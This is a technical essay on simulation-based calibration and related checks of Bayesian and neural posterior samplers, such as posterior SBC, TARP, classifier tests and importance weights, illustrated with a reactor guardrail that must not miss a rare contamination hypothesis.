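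A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for an error, not the error's size, so a small but consistent bias will produce a tiny p-value if there are enough replications. The result also depends on the choice of test quantity. In this problem the data fix the product of $g$ and $C_d$ quite well but hardly constrain either one separately. Errors in how a sampler trades one off against the other could therefore leave the ranks of the product unchanged.

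A pass also does not show that the data were informative. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) ran SBC with 999 simulations on a model of how closely a decision-maker's choices follow expected utility. The ranks were consistent with uniformity for every parameter, but the posterior for beliefs and utilities was hardly narrower than the prior, because the choices contained little information about them. The sampler could still pass because an exact posterior can be that wide. Helzner also notes that uniform ranks for each parameter are necessary but not sufficient for a correct joint posterior. Testers can catch more errors by ranking quantities that depend on both the data and the hypothesis.

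### Why SBC cannot detect model error

SBC draws both the true parameter values and the data from the model, and the sampler is supposed to return the posterior of that same model. SBC uses no real-world observations. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) makes explicit the assumption that the model generated the data, by using one symbol for both the fitted model and the true source of the data. If the model is wrong about the world, the simulated data are wrong in the same way, and the ranks stay uniform.

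The second plant is such a case. Its sampler would pass however many replications were run. Cook and colleagues warned in 2006 against confusing their test with a check of the model, and Talts and colleagues state that SBC does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to contain the truth. Checking the model requires real observations. A posterior predictive check, for instance, compares them with data that the fitted model predicts.

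SBC can detect a difference between two versions of a model. Modrák and colleagues list three components that have to agree: the simulator, the model as coded for inference, and the algorithm that computes the posterior. A failure means at least one of them does not match the others, but SBC alone can't determine which. In the experiment with two priors, the algorithm was correct and the two coded models differed. For an amortized network, the model used for inference may be implicit in the training data, so a network trained on simulations from an outdated prior would fail in the same way.

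Simpson suggests using this deliberately to test a simplified model, by simulating from the more accurate model, fitting the simplified one and checking how far the ranks depart from uniform. The engineers at the second plant could do the same by adding C to their simulator with a prior probability of 0.1, without changing the sampler. The top rank would then come up 19 per cent of the time, as in the first plant. But they would first have to think of contamination, and could then simply add it to the model.

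Even for inference error, passing the test is evidence only about the sampler's average performance over data sets simulated from the prior. The data a guardrail observes may be unlike almost all of these, and a sampler that is accurate on average can still be wrong on the observed data. A variant called posterior SBC addresses this by simulating new data from hypotheses that fit the observed data.

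## Which faulty samplers pass simulation-based calibration?

A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes SBC on every test quantity that depends only on the hypothesis. The tester also draws each true hypothesis from the prior, so the truth is equally likely to take any rank among the sampler's draws.

In the reactor example, the sampler would produce A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, whatever the instruments showed. The average harm across its samples would always be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.102. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the heating every time, and one with a threshold of 0.11 would allow it every time, even if the readings made contamination almost certain.

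This fault can arise in practice. Modrák and colleagues mention approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods that keep the hypotheses whose simulated data resemble the observed data. Such a method may learn nothing from the data and return the prior. Several earlier papers treated SBC's failure to detect this fault as a built-in limit. Modrák and colleagues showed that the failure occurs because people had almost always used individual parameters as test quantities, and that adding quantities that also depend on the data fixes it.

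### How errors cancel out

Suppose the plant's only instrument is a contamination alarm, which sounds with probability 0.8 under C and 0.1 under A or B. The alarm will sound in 17 per cent of replications. C is true in 47 per cent of those and in 2.4 per cent of the others, but the sampler that returns the prior gives C a probability of 10 per cent in both cases.

The test quantity is 1 for C and 0 for A and B, and each replication uses a single draw, so the rank is either 0 or 1. After an alarm, the truth is C far more often than the draw is, so rank 1 is too common. Without an alarm, the truth is C less often than the draw is, so rank 1 is slightly too rare. Replications without an alarm are much more numerous, and the two errors cancel exactly over all replications.

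Theorem 5 of the paper shows that a sampler with the wrong distribution of the test quantity can pass only if uneven ranks in one group of data sets are offset by those in another. This is because, for any one data set, the ranks are uniform if and only if the sampler has the right distribution of the test quantity for that data set.

A tester could split the replications into groups by their data and check each group. Modrák and colleagues found this impractical in most cases, because each group contains fewer replications and every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. They suggest reversing the order of the test quantity for some of the data, so that the errors add up. In the plant, the likelihood reverses the order automatically. After an alarm, C has the highest likelihood of the three hypotheses (0.8 against 0.1), and without one it has the lowest (0.2 against 0.9).

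| Replications | Share | Rank 1 when the quantity is "is it C?" | Rank 1 when the quantity is the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| No alarm | 83% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| All | 100% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

An exact sampler would give 50 per cent in every cell of the last two columns.

### The ideal test quantity and a practical substitute

Theorem 6 identifies a test quantity that detects any error at all. Writing $q(h \mid D)$ for the sampler's distribution, it is the ratio

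$$g(h, D) = \frac{P(h \mid D)}{q(h \mid D)}$$

A hypothesis with a ratio above 1 turns up more often as the truth than among the draws, because the sampler produces it too rarely. The reverse holds for a ratio below 1. On any data set where the sampler is wrong, the truth therefore tends to have a higher ratio than the draws, which makes high ranks too common. Errors on different data sets cannot cancel, because they all push the ranks upward. For the sampler that never produces C, the ratio on the plant's original readings is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 for A, 0.3/0.375 = 0.8 for B and infinite for C.

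The catch is that computing $g$ requires the exact posterior, and anyone who has that can compare it with the sampler directly. Bayes' rule suggests a substitute:

$$g(h, D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{P(D)\,q(h \mid D)}$$

The evidence $P(D)$ is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the ranks. If the sampler returns the prior, $q(h \mid D)$ equals $P(h)$ and the two cancel, which leaves only the likelihood. Ranking by likelihood is then the same as ranking by the ideal quantity, and enough simulations are certain to reveal the fault. For other faults, the likelihood is only one factor of the ideal quantity, so ranking by it isn't guaranteed to reveal them.

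Modrák and colleagues still recommend the likelihood of the whole data set as a default. It is usually easy to compute, and it tends to respond to errors in how the parameters vary together because it depends on all of them in a complicated way. Testers normally use its logarithm, which gives the same ranks.

The recommendation suits a guardrail, whose hypotheses each assign a probability to the data by definition, but not problems like Delaunoy's falling feather, where the likelihood can't be computed.

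### Samplers that ignore part of the data

Theorem 7 covers samplers that use some of the data correctly and ignore the rest, perhaps because of a programming error. Let $t(D)$ be the part of the data that the sampler uses. If the sampler returns the exact posterior given $t(D)$, it passes SBC on every test quantity that depends on the data only through $t(D)$. This is because the sampler is exact for a smaller model in which only $t(D)$ is observed, and SBC gives the same results on these test quantities under either model. If $t(D)$ is constant, the sampler ignores all the data and returns the prior. Other choices of $t$ describe a sampler that skips some measurements or rounds them all to whole numbers.

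A corollary limits what any fixed list of test quantities can detect. If two groups of data sets have different likelihoods but no quantity on the list distinguishes them, then some wrong sampler passes on the whole list, namely one that doesn't distinguish the groups either. If a sampler at the plant used the thermometers correctly but ignored the alarm, no quantity based only on the hypothesis and the temperatures would reveal the error.

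### How many simulations each fault needs

Modrák and colleagues measured how many simulations it takes to detect a sampler fault with different quantities, using a model whose exact posterior is known. The model has two unknown parameters, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Their prior is normal, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and each measurement of the pair has normal errors with the same variances and correlation. With $n$ measurements, the posterior is normal, with a mean of $n/(n+1)$ times the average measurement and variances of $1/(n+1)$. Most of the experiments used three measurements. The team planted a fault in the sampler and added simulations until the ranks departed from uniformity at the 5 per cent level.

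| Fault | $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ separately | Likelihood of all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Pass | Fails after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 3 measurements | Pass | Fails reliably after about 20 |
| Ignores 1 of 20 measurements | Pass | Discrepancy still small after 1,000 |
| Omits the correlation | Pass | Fails relatively quickly, before any other quantity |

The second and third rows differ because the errors differ in size. Ignoring one measurement out of three makes the sampler's posterior standard deviation about 15 per cent too large, but ignoring one out of twenty makes it only 2.5 per cent too large. Testing the likelihood of just the ignored measurement revealed the fault fairly quickly even with twenty measurements, but a tester would have to suspect that measurement or check them all.

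The likelihood was also among the quantities that revealed the error soonest when the team added a small random bias to each posterior. The team also built a sampler whose errors would cancel, giving too many low ranks when the average measurement was positive and too many high ranks otherwise. The absolute value of $\mu_1$ revealed this fault immediately, while detecting it with the likelihood took many more simulations.

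In a case adapted from a question on Stan's user forum, a program for drawing ordered lists of proportions had an exponent that was off by one. Because the error affected the prior, checking the prior density or the first proportion revealed it fastest, while checking the likelihood revealed it slowly. Modrák and colleagues therefore advise adding a few quantities to the test that match the likely faults and the purpose of the model. Each added quantity raises the risk of a false alarm, and correcting for that risk makes the whole test less sensitive.

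They found it hard to think of an accidental bug that simulation-based calibration would miss when it checks a few well-chosen quantities. This is some reassurance about hand-written programs, but it is weaker evidence about a neural network, whose errors come from training and may not resemble a programmer's mistakes.

### Tests of all the parameters together

Many researchers who use neural samplers check the coverage of regions that involve all the parameters, as well as intervals for single parameters. They usually choose the highest-density region, which is the smallest region with the required probability. They test it by ranking the true parameter values and the draws by the probability density that the sampler gives them. This method handles any number of parameters at once, but some generative networks can produce draws and not compute their density.

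*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that needs only draws, called TARP ("tests of accuracy with random points"). Each replication runs as in SBC, except that the tester also picks a random reference point in parameter space and records the share of draws that lie closer to it than the truth does. With an exact sampler and many draws, this share is uniform between 0 and 1 across replications. TARP is thus a form of SBC in which the test quantity is the distance to a random point.

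In one experiment, Lemos and colleagues gave a sampler a bias that varied with the true parameter value, designed so that the coverage of highest-density regions would stay perfect, and TARP detected it. They also reconstructed images of distant galaxies, each with 256 unknown pixel values, using 500 simulations and 1,000 draws per simulation. TARP passed an exact sampler and detected the error in a subtly biased one.

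They proved that a sampler is exact if its coverage is correct for every rule that places the reference point according to the data. The reference point has to depend on the data. They tested a sampler that returned the prior, using 500 simulations with 50 precise measurements of a single number in each. The sampler passed both the highest-density test and TARP with reference points chosen independently of the data. It failed when the reference point was the first measurement plus a random number between 0 and 1, because the test quantity then depended on the data as well as the hypothesis, as it does when the likelihood is the test quantity.

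The theorem also assumes that the sampler gives some probability to everything the exact posterior allows, so it does not cover a sampler that never produces C. No tester can try every placement rule, either. *TILING I* (2026), a study of the early universe, cautions that in practice TARP's guarantee is limited by how the test is implemented and weakens as the number of parameters grows. For *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2025), researchers ran both tests on ten parameters together. In their experience, the highest-density test was usually more sensitive, although only TARP has a theorem of this kind.

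### Correct coverage, too little information

A sampler that passes these tests may still leave much of the information in its data unused. In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) studied $f_{\text{NL}}$, a number that measures how far density fluctuations in the early universe departed from a normal distribution. They estimated it from two summaries of simulated dark-matter maps: the power spectrum, which describes how matter clusters in pairs, and the bispectrum, which describes how it clusters in threes. A posterior based on both should usually be at least as narrow as one based on either alone.

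It did so in 84.3 per cent of 1,000 test simulations with a conventional likelihood calculation, but in only 6.7 per cent with a neural network that had passed SBC and TARP.

Theorem 7 suggests how this could happen. If a network compresses the two summaries badly but computes the right posterior for the compressed version, its coverage is perfect but its posterior is needlessly wide. The figures fit this explanation. In the 1,000 test simulations, all with a true $f_{\text{NL}}$ of zero, the network's 68 per cent intervals contained the truth 62 per cent of the time. If the intervals had merely been too wide for the network's errors, they would have contained the truth more than 68 per cent of the time, so its estimates must have been correspondingly inaccurate.

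The comparison has weaknesses. The conventional calculation assumes normally distributed data, and the power spectrum was the only tested summary that passed every check of that assumption. Extra data can also widen an individual posterior, because they are guaranteed to add information only on average. Alokda and colleagues compared the network's combined posteriors with the conventional single-summary ones and concluded that differences between the two methods could not explain the result. But only 1,000 simulations with varying $f_{\text{NL}}$ were available, and training used 800. That left at most 200 fresh ones for SBC and TARP, so a moderate calibration error could have gone unnoticed.

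The team had used SBC and TARP to choose the network's training settings. A second version, with settings chosen by the ordinary training loss, reached 19.8 per cent on the same comparison. Selecting a network for its calibration evidently didn't make it use the data better. The average log density at the true parameter values, which Delaunoy used to compare samplers, penalises a needlessly wide posterior. But unless the score of an exact posterior is known, it can only show that one sampler is better than another.

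An uninformative posterior can be as dangerous for a guardrail as a miscalibrated one. If the plant's sampler ignored the alarm and the threshold were 11 per cent, its stated probability of 10 per cent for C would be correct on average but below the threshold, so the guardrail would allow the heating even while the alarm was sounding.

### An omission shows only in a quantity that responds to it

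Suppose now that each hypothesis about the reactor specifies both a chemistry and whether a contaminant is present. Contamination is equally likely with every chemistry and does not change the probability of any instrument reading. A sampler draws chemistries from the correct posterior but always reports that the reactor is clean. Ranks based on the speed of the reaction or on the likelihood will still be uniform. The fault appears only if the tester ranks something that contamination affects, such as the probability that heating causes an explosion.

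Medical imaging has the same problem, because different states of the brain can produce identical measurements. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, split the unknown image into a part that the measurements determine, apart from noise, and a part that doesn't affect them. The likelihood doesn't depend on the second part, so they ranked its overall size and how strongly it was concentrated in a single component. A faulty sampler that reversed the sign of every correct draw would still pass on both quantities, since neither depends on sign.

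If a test quantity has its highest value at the missing hypothesis, C, and only there, errors elsewhere can't hide the omission once there are enough draws. Let $w$ be the probability that C is true and the data are of a kind for which the sampler never produces C. The truth will then rank above all $L$ draws in at least a share $w$ of replications. With an exact sampler, that share would be $1/(L+1)$. Once $L$ is large enough for $w$ to exceed this, the ranks can't be uniform, whatever the sampler does on other data. Modrák and colleagues prove a special case, in which the unknown is the bias of a coin and the data are a single toss.

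### The cost of rare hypotheses

The tester also has to draw the missing hypothesis as a truth. If its prior weight is $p$, the chance of drawing it at least once in $N$ replications is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 95 per cent chance requires about $3/p$ replications, which would be about 3,000 if C had a prior weight of 0.001.

One appearance is rarely enough to reveal the omission, because an exact sampler also puts some truths in the top rank. With $p$ = 0.001 and 99 draws per replication, an exact sampler would put 1 per cent of truths there and a sampler that omitted C 1.1 per cent. Separating the two by three standard deviations would take about 90,000 replications. With 999 draws per replication, the shares would be 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, and 9,000 replications would be enough. Both tests require about 9 million draws in total.

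The obvious shortcut is to simulate C more often, say in half of the replications. Without a correction this invalidates the test. If the data contained no information, an exact sampler would rightly produce C once in a thousand draws, the truth would be C half the time, and the sampler would fail badly. The tester can correct for this by giving each replication a weight of $P(h_0)/Q(h_0)$, where $Q$ is the distribution that the truths now come from. Then, for an exact sampler,

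$$\sum_{h} Q(h)\,\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}\,\Pr(\text{rank} = r \mid h) \;=\; \sum_{h} P(h)\,\Pr(\text{rank} = r \mid h) \;=\; \frac{1}{L+1}$$

A replication with C as the truth gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the others get 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted histogram is valid, but with 99 draws the tester would need about twice as many replications as before, because most of the noise in the top rank comes from A and B, which now appear half as often.

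Another option is to change the prior in both the simulator and the sampler. A network trained on the old prior can't switch to a new one, but the tester can reweight its draws by $Q(h)/P(h)$, which gives each draw of C a weight of 500 and every other draw a weight of about one half. The weighted draws then approximate the posterior under the new prior. If the sampler never produces C, reweighting can't add it, and the truth will lie above all the draws in half of the replications.

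For a hypothesis that the tester can write down, it is much cheaper to simulate from that hypothesis alone. With an exact sampler, the truth and the $L$ draws are interchangeable. If C occurs exactly once among these $L+1$ values, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that the truth is C and no draw is C is at most $1/(L+1)$. Dividing by the prior weight gives

$$\Pr(\text{no draw is C} \mid \text{the truth is C}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{p\,(L+1)}$$

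With $p$ = 0.001 and 9,999 draws, the bound is 0.1. If the tester simulates three data sets from C, the probability that an exact sampler never produces C for any of them is at most one in a thousand. The test takes about 30,000 draws instead of 9 million.

This detects a sampler that never produces C, but one that produces C too rarely could still pass. Checking the probabilities themselves again requires a mixture of truths. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) explains that, among cases in which a statistical model gets posterior probability $q$, it should be the true model in a share $q$. A sampler that returns the prior also has this property, because it always gives C probability $p$ and C is the truth in a share $p$ of replications.

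The bound also works for a class of hypotheses, such as all those that give an action more than a 50 per cent chance of causing harm, provided the tester knows the class's total prior weight $p$ and can draw from the prior within the class. If the tester can find members only by drawing from the full prior, they still need about $3/p$ draws to be reasonably sure of finding one.

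## Can a sampler be checked on the data actually observed?

Ordinary simulation-based calibration averages over every data set that the prior can generate, but a guardrail acts on only one. Suppose the plant's sampler omits C only when the instruments give the readings in the reactor example, and is exact on all other data. Those readings come up in 6 per cent of replications. In those replications, with nine draws, the truth takes the top rank 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. Over all replications the figure is 11.1 per cent, which is too close to 10 to distinguish reliably with a thousand replications.

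Simulations almost never reproduce a realistic data set exactly, so keeping only the replications that match the observed readings would leave almost none to test. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the true parameter values from the posterior for the observed data, so the test uses only values that fit those data.

### How posterior SBC works

Let $D$ be the observed data. Each replication has four steps.

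1. Run the sampler on $D$ and take one draw, $h_0$, to serve as the truth.
2. Simulate a further data set $D'$ from $h_0$.
3. Run the sampler on $D$ and $D'$ together and collect $L$ draws.
4. Rank $h_0$ among those draws.

If the sampler is exact, the ranks are uniform for the same reason as in ordinary SBC, with the posterior now playing the part of the prior:

$$P(h_0 \mid D)\,P(D' \mid h_0) \;=\; P(D' \mid D)\,P(h_0 \mid D, D')$$

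In the reactor example, suppose the further data are a single reading of the contamination alarm, which sounds with probability 0.8 under C and 0.1 under A or B. The exact posterior gives C a weight of 0.2, so C is true in 200 of 1,000 replications. The alarm sounds in 160 of those 200 and in 80 of the other 800. C is therefore true in two-thirds of the 240 replications with an alarm, and an exact sampler that uses both the original readings and the alarm gives C that same probability.

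The third step has to include the observed data. If the sampler used only the alarm, it would start again from C's prior weight of 0.1 and give C a probability of 47 per cent, so even an exact sampler would fail the check.

The identity follows from Bayesian updating, so it holds even when the model is wrong. Posterior SBC is therefore useful for checking a sampler on real data that its model describes badly. Passing is no evidence for the model, though, because the test never compares the observed data with the model's predictions.

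A failure can come from either run of the sampler. The second run uses about twice as much data as the first. If the extra data makes that run too slow or the two posteriors too different, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using random subsets so that the combined data set is no larger than the original.

### Three case studies

The first case study used a multilevel model with 50 groups of five observations. The group means vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and observations within a group vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model has a centred and a non-centred version, as in the eight-schools experiment, but here each produces a funnel-shaped posterior for some data. Ordinary SBC with 500 replications detected no problem with either version.

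The team then ran posterior SBC, again with 500 replications, on two data sets. For data generated with $\tau$ = 1.96 and $\sigma$ = 0.06, the centred version passed and the non-centred one failed on $\tau$ and the overall mean. With the two values swapped, the centred version clearly overestimated $\tau$, while the non-centred one did much better. Ordinary SBC had missed both faults because each affects only a small part of the prior.

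Stan's automatic warnings also flagged the troubled runs. Unlike the rank plots from posterior SBC, however, the warnings don't show the direction or size of an error.

In the second study, ordinary SBC found a problem that did not matter for the observed data. The model uses differential equations to describe how hare and lynx populations rise and fall, and the data were Canadian pelt counts from 1900 to 1920. Ordinary SBC produced too few high ranks for the likelihood, but showed no problem with any individual parameter. Posterior SBC found no problem. The prior gave considerable weight to combinations of parameters that the pelt counts ruled out, and the sampler worked poorly only for those. These combinations were also slow to fit, so 250 replications of ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours, while 500 of posterior SBC took 2.5.

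The third study is the closest to a guardrail, because its samplers were neural networks. The team trained one network for each of two models of human decision-making that combine choices with brain recordings. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. The first network showed minor miscalibration on one of two real data sets and none on the other. The second was badly miscalibrated on both for one parameter, the average time the brain takes to encode what the eyes see.

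Both networks had passed ordinary SBC on simulated data sets of the original size and twice that size, so the extra data are unlikely to explain the failure. A more likely cause is that the real data differed from the training simulations.

### A hypothesis that the sampler always omits

Posterior SBC can miss an error that ordinary SBC can detect. On the original readings, the sampler that never produces C but is otherwise exact gives A a probability of 0.625 and B 0.375, so the truth in every replication is A or B. When the sampler runs again on the combined data, it leaves out C again, so the truth and the draws still match.

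To see that they match exactly, let $S$ be the set of hypotheses that the sampler can produce. Its distribution after the second run is

$$q(h \mid D, D') = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)\,P(D' \mid h)}{\sum_{h' \in S} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')\,P(D' \mid h')} = \frac{q(h \mid D)\,P(D' \mid h)}{\sum_{h' \in S} q(h' \mid D)\,P(D' \mid h')}$$

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule with the sampler's first output, $q(h \mid D)$, as the prior. The truths come from that same distribution, so the test is equivalent to ordinary SBC for a model without C. The sampler is exact for that model, so the ranks are uniform for every test quantity, including the probability of harm and the likelihood. Ordinary SBC for the full model instead draws the truths from the model's prior, which produces C one time in ten whether or not the sampler can, and the top rank comes up 19 per cent of the time.

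Posterior SBC checks whether the sampler updates correctly from its own starting point, but that starting point can be wrong. A sampler that gave C a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2 would still pass if it updated that weight correctly. The test also can't distinguish the two plants described earlier, one with a faulty sampler and one with a model that lacks C, because both produce the same truths, simulated data and draws.

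The check does detect an inconsistent omission. If the sampler missed C when given the original readings but was exact when it also had the alarm reading, C would appear among the draws but never as the true value. With nine draws and "is it C?" as the test quantity, the top rank would occur about 5.5 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

Säilynoja and colleagues address consistent errors in one sentence, calling it "very unlikely" that a biased result would remain consistent as data are added. They also state that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the sampler. They do not discuss hypotheses that the sampler never produces.

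Their judgement is reasonable for the errors they have in mind, such as a Markov chain stuck outside a funnel or a numerical error in solving differential equations, because more data usually change how such errors behave. It applies much less well to a network that learns by scoring hypotheses it generated itself. If the network never encountered C during training, more data from A and B would not lead it to start producing C. Bengio regards this missing mode as the serious danger.

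*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) comes closer to checking a sampler on the observed data, using a generalisation of SBC called localized SBC. The tester broadens the fitted posterior, then draws truths from the result and also uses it as the prior for the second run. In Picchini's implementation the fitted posterior is a mixture of normal distributions, and the tester might, for instance, widen each one by 25 per cent. This can expose a sampler that is overconfident near the hypotheses it already produces.

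However, the centres of the mixture still come from the fit, and the implementation drops components with negligible weight. Widening the neighbourhood of A and B won't reach a separate hypothesis such as C. Drawing a small share of the truths from the original prior would reach C if its prior weight is large enough for it to be drawn. Picchini does this when generating training data, but not in the calibration test, to guard against a fit that has collapsed too early.

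### Training a classifier to find the difference

Another way to check a sampler on particular data still draws the true hypotheses from the prior. *L-C2ST* (Linhart et al., 2023) trains a classifier to distinguish the sampler's draws from exact posterior draws. Exact draws are unavailable for the observed data, but every simulated data set comes with one, because the hypothesis that generated it counts as a draw from its exact posterior, as in SBC.

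The training set has two classes. One contains simulated data sets paired with the hypotheses that generated them, and the other contains simulated data sets paired with hypotheses that the sampler produced for them. With equal numbers in each class, a perfect classifier would give a pair the following probability of coming from the sampler:

$$d(h, D) = \frac{q(h \mid D)}{q(h \mid D) + P(h \mid D)}$$

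The classifier's output, $d$, should be one half wherever the sampler is exact. For the observed data, the tester runs the sampler, applies the classifier to the draws and averages $(d - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. To find out how large this average gets by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the class labels, retrains the classifier and recomputes the average. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs with an average at least as large as the original. A small p-value is evidence that the sampler's distribution for these data differs from the model's exact posterior.

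In principle this detects the omission of C, even though the tester applies the classifier only to draws of A and B. On the plant's readings, $d$ is 0.625/(0.625 + 0.5) = 0.556 for A and 0.375/(0.375 + 0.3) = 0.556 for B. Both exceed one half because the sampler gives A and B the weight that belongs to C.

The signal shrinks quickly as the missing hypothesis becomes less probable. If C's exact posterior weight were 0.01, $d$ would be 0.5025 for both A and B, and the classifier would have to be accurate to a quarter of a percentage point. Yet a guardrail may need to act on a hypothesis with that weight. The evidence is much clearer at C, where $d$ is zero, but the average never includes C. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends also plotting the classifier's output across the range of hypotheses to find where the sampler needs improvement. This plot could reveal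 C, provided it covers hypotheses the sampler doesn't produce.

The guarantee also assumes a perfect classifier. A real one learns from simulated data sets and has to generalise to the observed one, so it can miss an error there or report one that occurs only on other data. *MIRA* (2026), which proposes a rival score, gives an example with 50 unknown parameters in which the classifier test loses most of its power. The sampler's normal distribution has the same means and variances as the exact posterior but lighter tails. A newer method, *CoLT*, trains a network to search for the hypotheses at which the sampler deviates most from the exact posterior.

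### Sending doubtful data to a slower method

When a sampler may be wrong about some data sets, the operator can use a slower method for only those. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this. The operator first trains a network, and retrains it if it fails ordinary SBC or can't recover known parameter values from simulated data. Each observed data set then goes through up to three stages.

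The first stage accepts the network's draws if the data look typical of the training simulations. It reduces each data set to a few summary numbers and measures how far they are from the training average using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for their spread and correlation. Data sets further out than 95 per cent of the training simulations go to the second stage, which reweights the draws towards the exact posterior. This stage accepts the result if Pareto-k, an estimate of the heaviness of the weights' upper tail, is at most 0.7. The third stage runs 2,048 short Markov chains starting from the network's draws. It accepts their output if nested $\hat{R}$, a measure of how much groups of chains disagree, is below 1.01, where 1 means full agreement.

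Li and colleagues tried this on four problems with 34,526 data sets in total.

| Problem | Data sets | Accepted at stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Human decision times | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

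So many data sets from the first problem went on to later steps because the team had deliberately simulated them from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The whole exercise took half a day of computing, compared with an estimated ten days to run Markov chains on every data set.

About 89 per cent of the data sets thus never went beyond the first stage, which tests only whether the data are unusual. Li and colleagues point out that the posterior can be poor even when the data are typical. For up to 100 data sets per category, they compared the draws with long reference runs and found that those accepted at the first stage were mostly good, though less accurate than those from the later stages. They considered adding posterior SBC or L-C2ST to the first stage but kept the simpler test as the default. Posterior SBC needs extra simulations for every data set and a network trained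 on inputs twice as large, and L-C2ST is sensitive to how the classifier is built and trained.

For high-stakes uses, they suggest sending every data set at least to the second stage. That would help with many errors, but a sampler that consistently omits C could pass all three stages. The plant's readings may be typical. The weights in the second stage are equal for A and B, so their tail does not reveal the omission. In the third stage, every chain starts from A or B, and if C is hard to reach from there, the chains will agree without having visited it. Starting some chains elsewhere, for example from draws of the prior, would give them a better chance of reaching C.

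### Correcting the draws

If SBC shows that a sampler's posteriors are too narrow, the operator may be able to widen them without retraining. *Approximate posterior recalibration*, by Cai, Greengard, Goodrich and Gelman, proposes a simple way to do so. The operator runs ordinary SBC, finds how much wider the draws would have to be for the truth to fall inside their intervals as often as it should, and stretches the draws for the observed data by the same factor. For a quantity $f$ with mean $m$ over the draws, the corrected value is

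$$f_{\text{new}} = m + s\,(f - m)$$

One way to choose $s$ is to measure how many standard deviations each true value lies from the mean of its draws, then take the standard deviation of those distances. On the eight-schools model, the variational approximation that failed SBC in Talts and colleagues' regression experiment needed a factor of 2.48 for the overall mean effect. After the correction, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 95.8 per cent of the time.

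Compared with accurate Markov chain runs, however, the approximate posteriors were too narrow by a factor of only about two. They were also off-centre by an amount that varied between data sets, and the correction's extra widening made up for this on average. The corrected intervals therefore had the right coverage overall, but individual posteriors were still in the wrong place. Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration*, criticise the method for this excess width and for treating each parameter separately, which ignores how parameters vary together.

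Cai and colleagues also tried to focus the correction on the observed data by drawing the true parameter values from the posterior while still running the sampler on the simulated data alone. This gives wrong results even with an exact sampler, as in the alarm example. If the prior and the measurement error are both standard normal and the single measurement is 1, the exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The correction changes these to 0.75 and 0.61, which makes a correct posterior biased and overconfident.

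Stretching the draws by any factor leaves their mean unchanged, so it does not affect a guardrail that uses the averaging rule. With the sampler that omits C, the guardrail would still estimate the harm at 0.014 and allow the heating. A correction that also shifts the draws could raise the estimate, but the size of the shift would come from an average over simulated data and would not reflect how strongly the plant's own readings support C.

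Bretherton and colleagues offer a more flexible correction for samplers that give the truth very little probability. It shifts and stretches the draws in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last, until the distribution stops changing. They warn that the early rounds extrapolate when the draws and the exact posterior hardly overlap, and recommend checking the results of each round against the data. The method suits quantities that vary continuously, such as an infection rate, because shifting and stretching can move a wrong value gradually towards the right one, but it cannot turn a hypothesis about a clean reactor into one about a contaminated reactor.

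## What can importance weights reveal about hypotheses the sampler missed?

Importance weights compare how often a sampler produces a hypothesis with how often it should. They work on the observed data without simulations, and they can often correct the sampler's errors as well as detect them. But an operator normally computes them only for hypotheses the sampler has produced, so they may give almost no sign that it missed one.

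The *importance weight* of a sampled hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability $q(h \mid D)$ with which the sampler produces it:

$$w(h) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{q(h \mid D)}$$

An exact sampler produces each hypothesis with probability $P(h)\,P(D \mid h)/P(D)$, so all its weights equal the evidence, which is 0.06 in the reactor example. If the weights differ, the sampler produces the hypotheses with high weights too rarely compared with the others. To correct for this, the operator counts each draw in proportion to its weight. With $S$ draws, the corrected average harm is

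$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S} w(h_s)\, r_{h_s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{S} w(h_s)}$$

Suppose the sampler ignores the instrument readings and returns draws from the prior. The weights are then the likelihoods: 0.05 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C. Among 1,000 draws, about 600 will be A, 300 B and 100 C, with total weights of 30, 18 and 12. These totals are proportional to the exact posterior probabilities, so reweighting raises the average harm from 0.102 to the correct 0.191.

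Unequal weights make the corrected average noisier, because fewer draws determine the result. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures this loss:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_s w(h_s)\right)^2}{\sum_s w(h_s)^2}$$

For Markov chains, the effective sample size (ESS) accounts for correlation between draws, but here it accounts for differences in weight. $S$ draws are worth $S$ exact ones if all the weights are equal, but only about one if a single draw has nearly all the weight. The sampler that returns the prior has an ESS of about 90 per cent of $S$.

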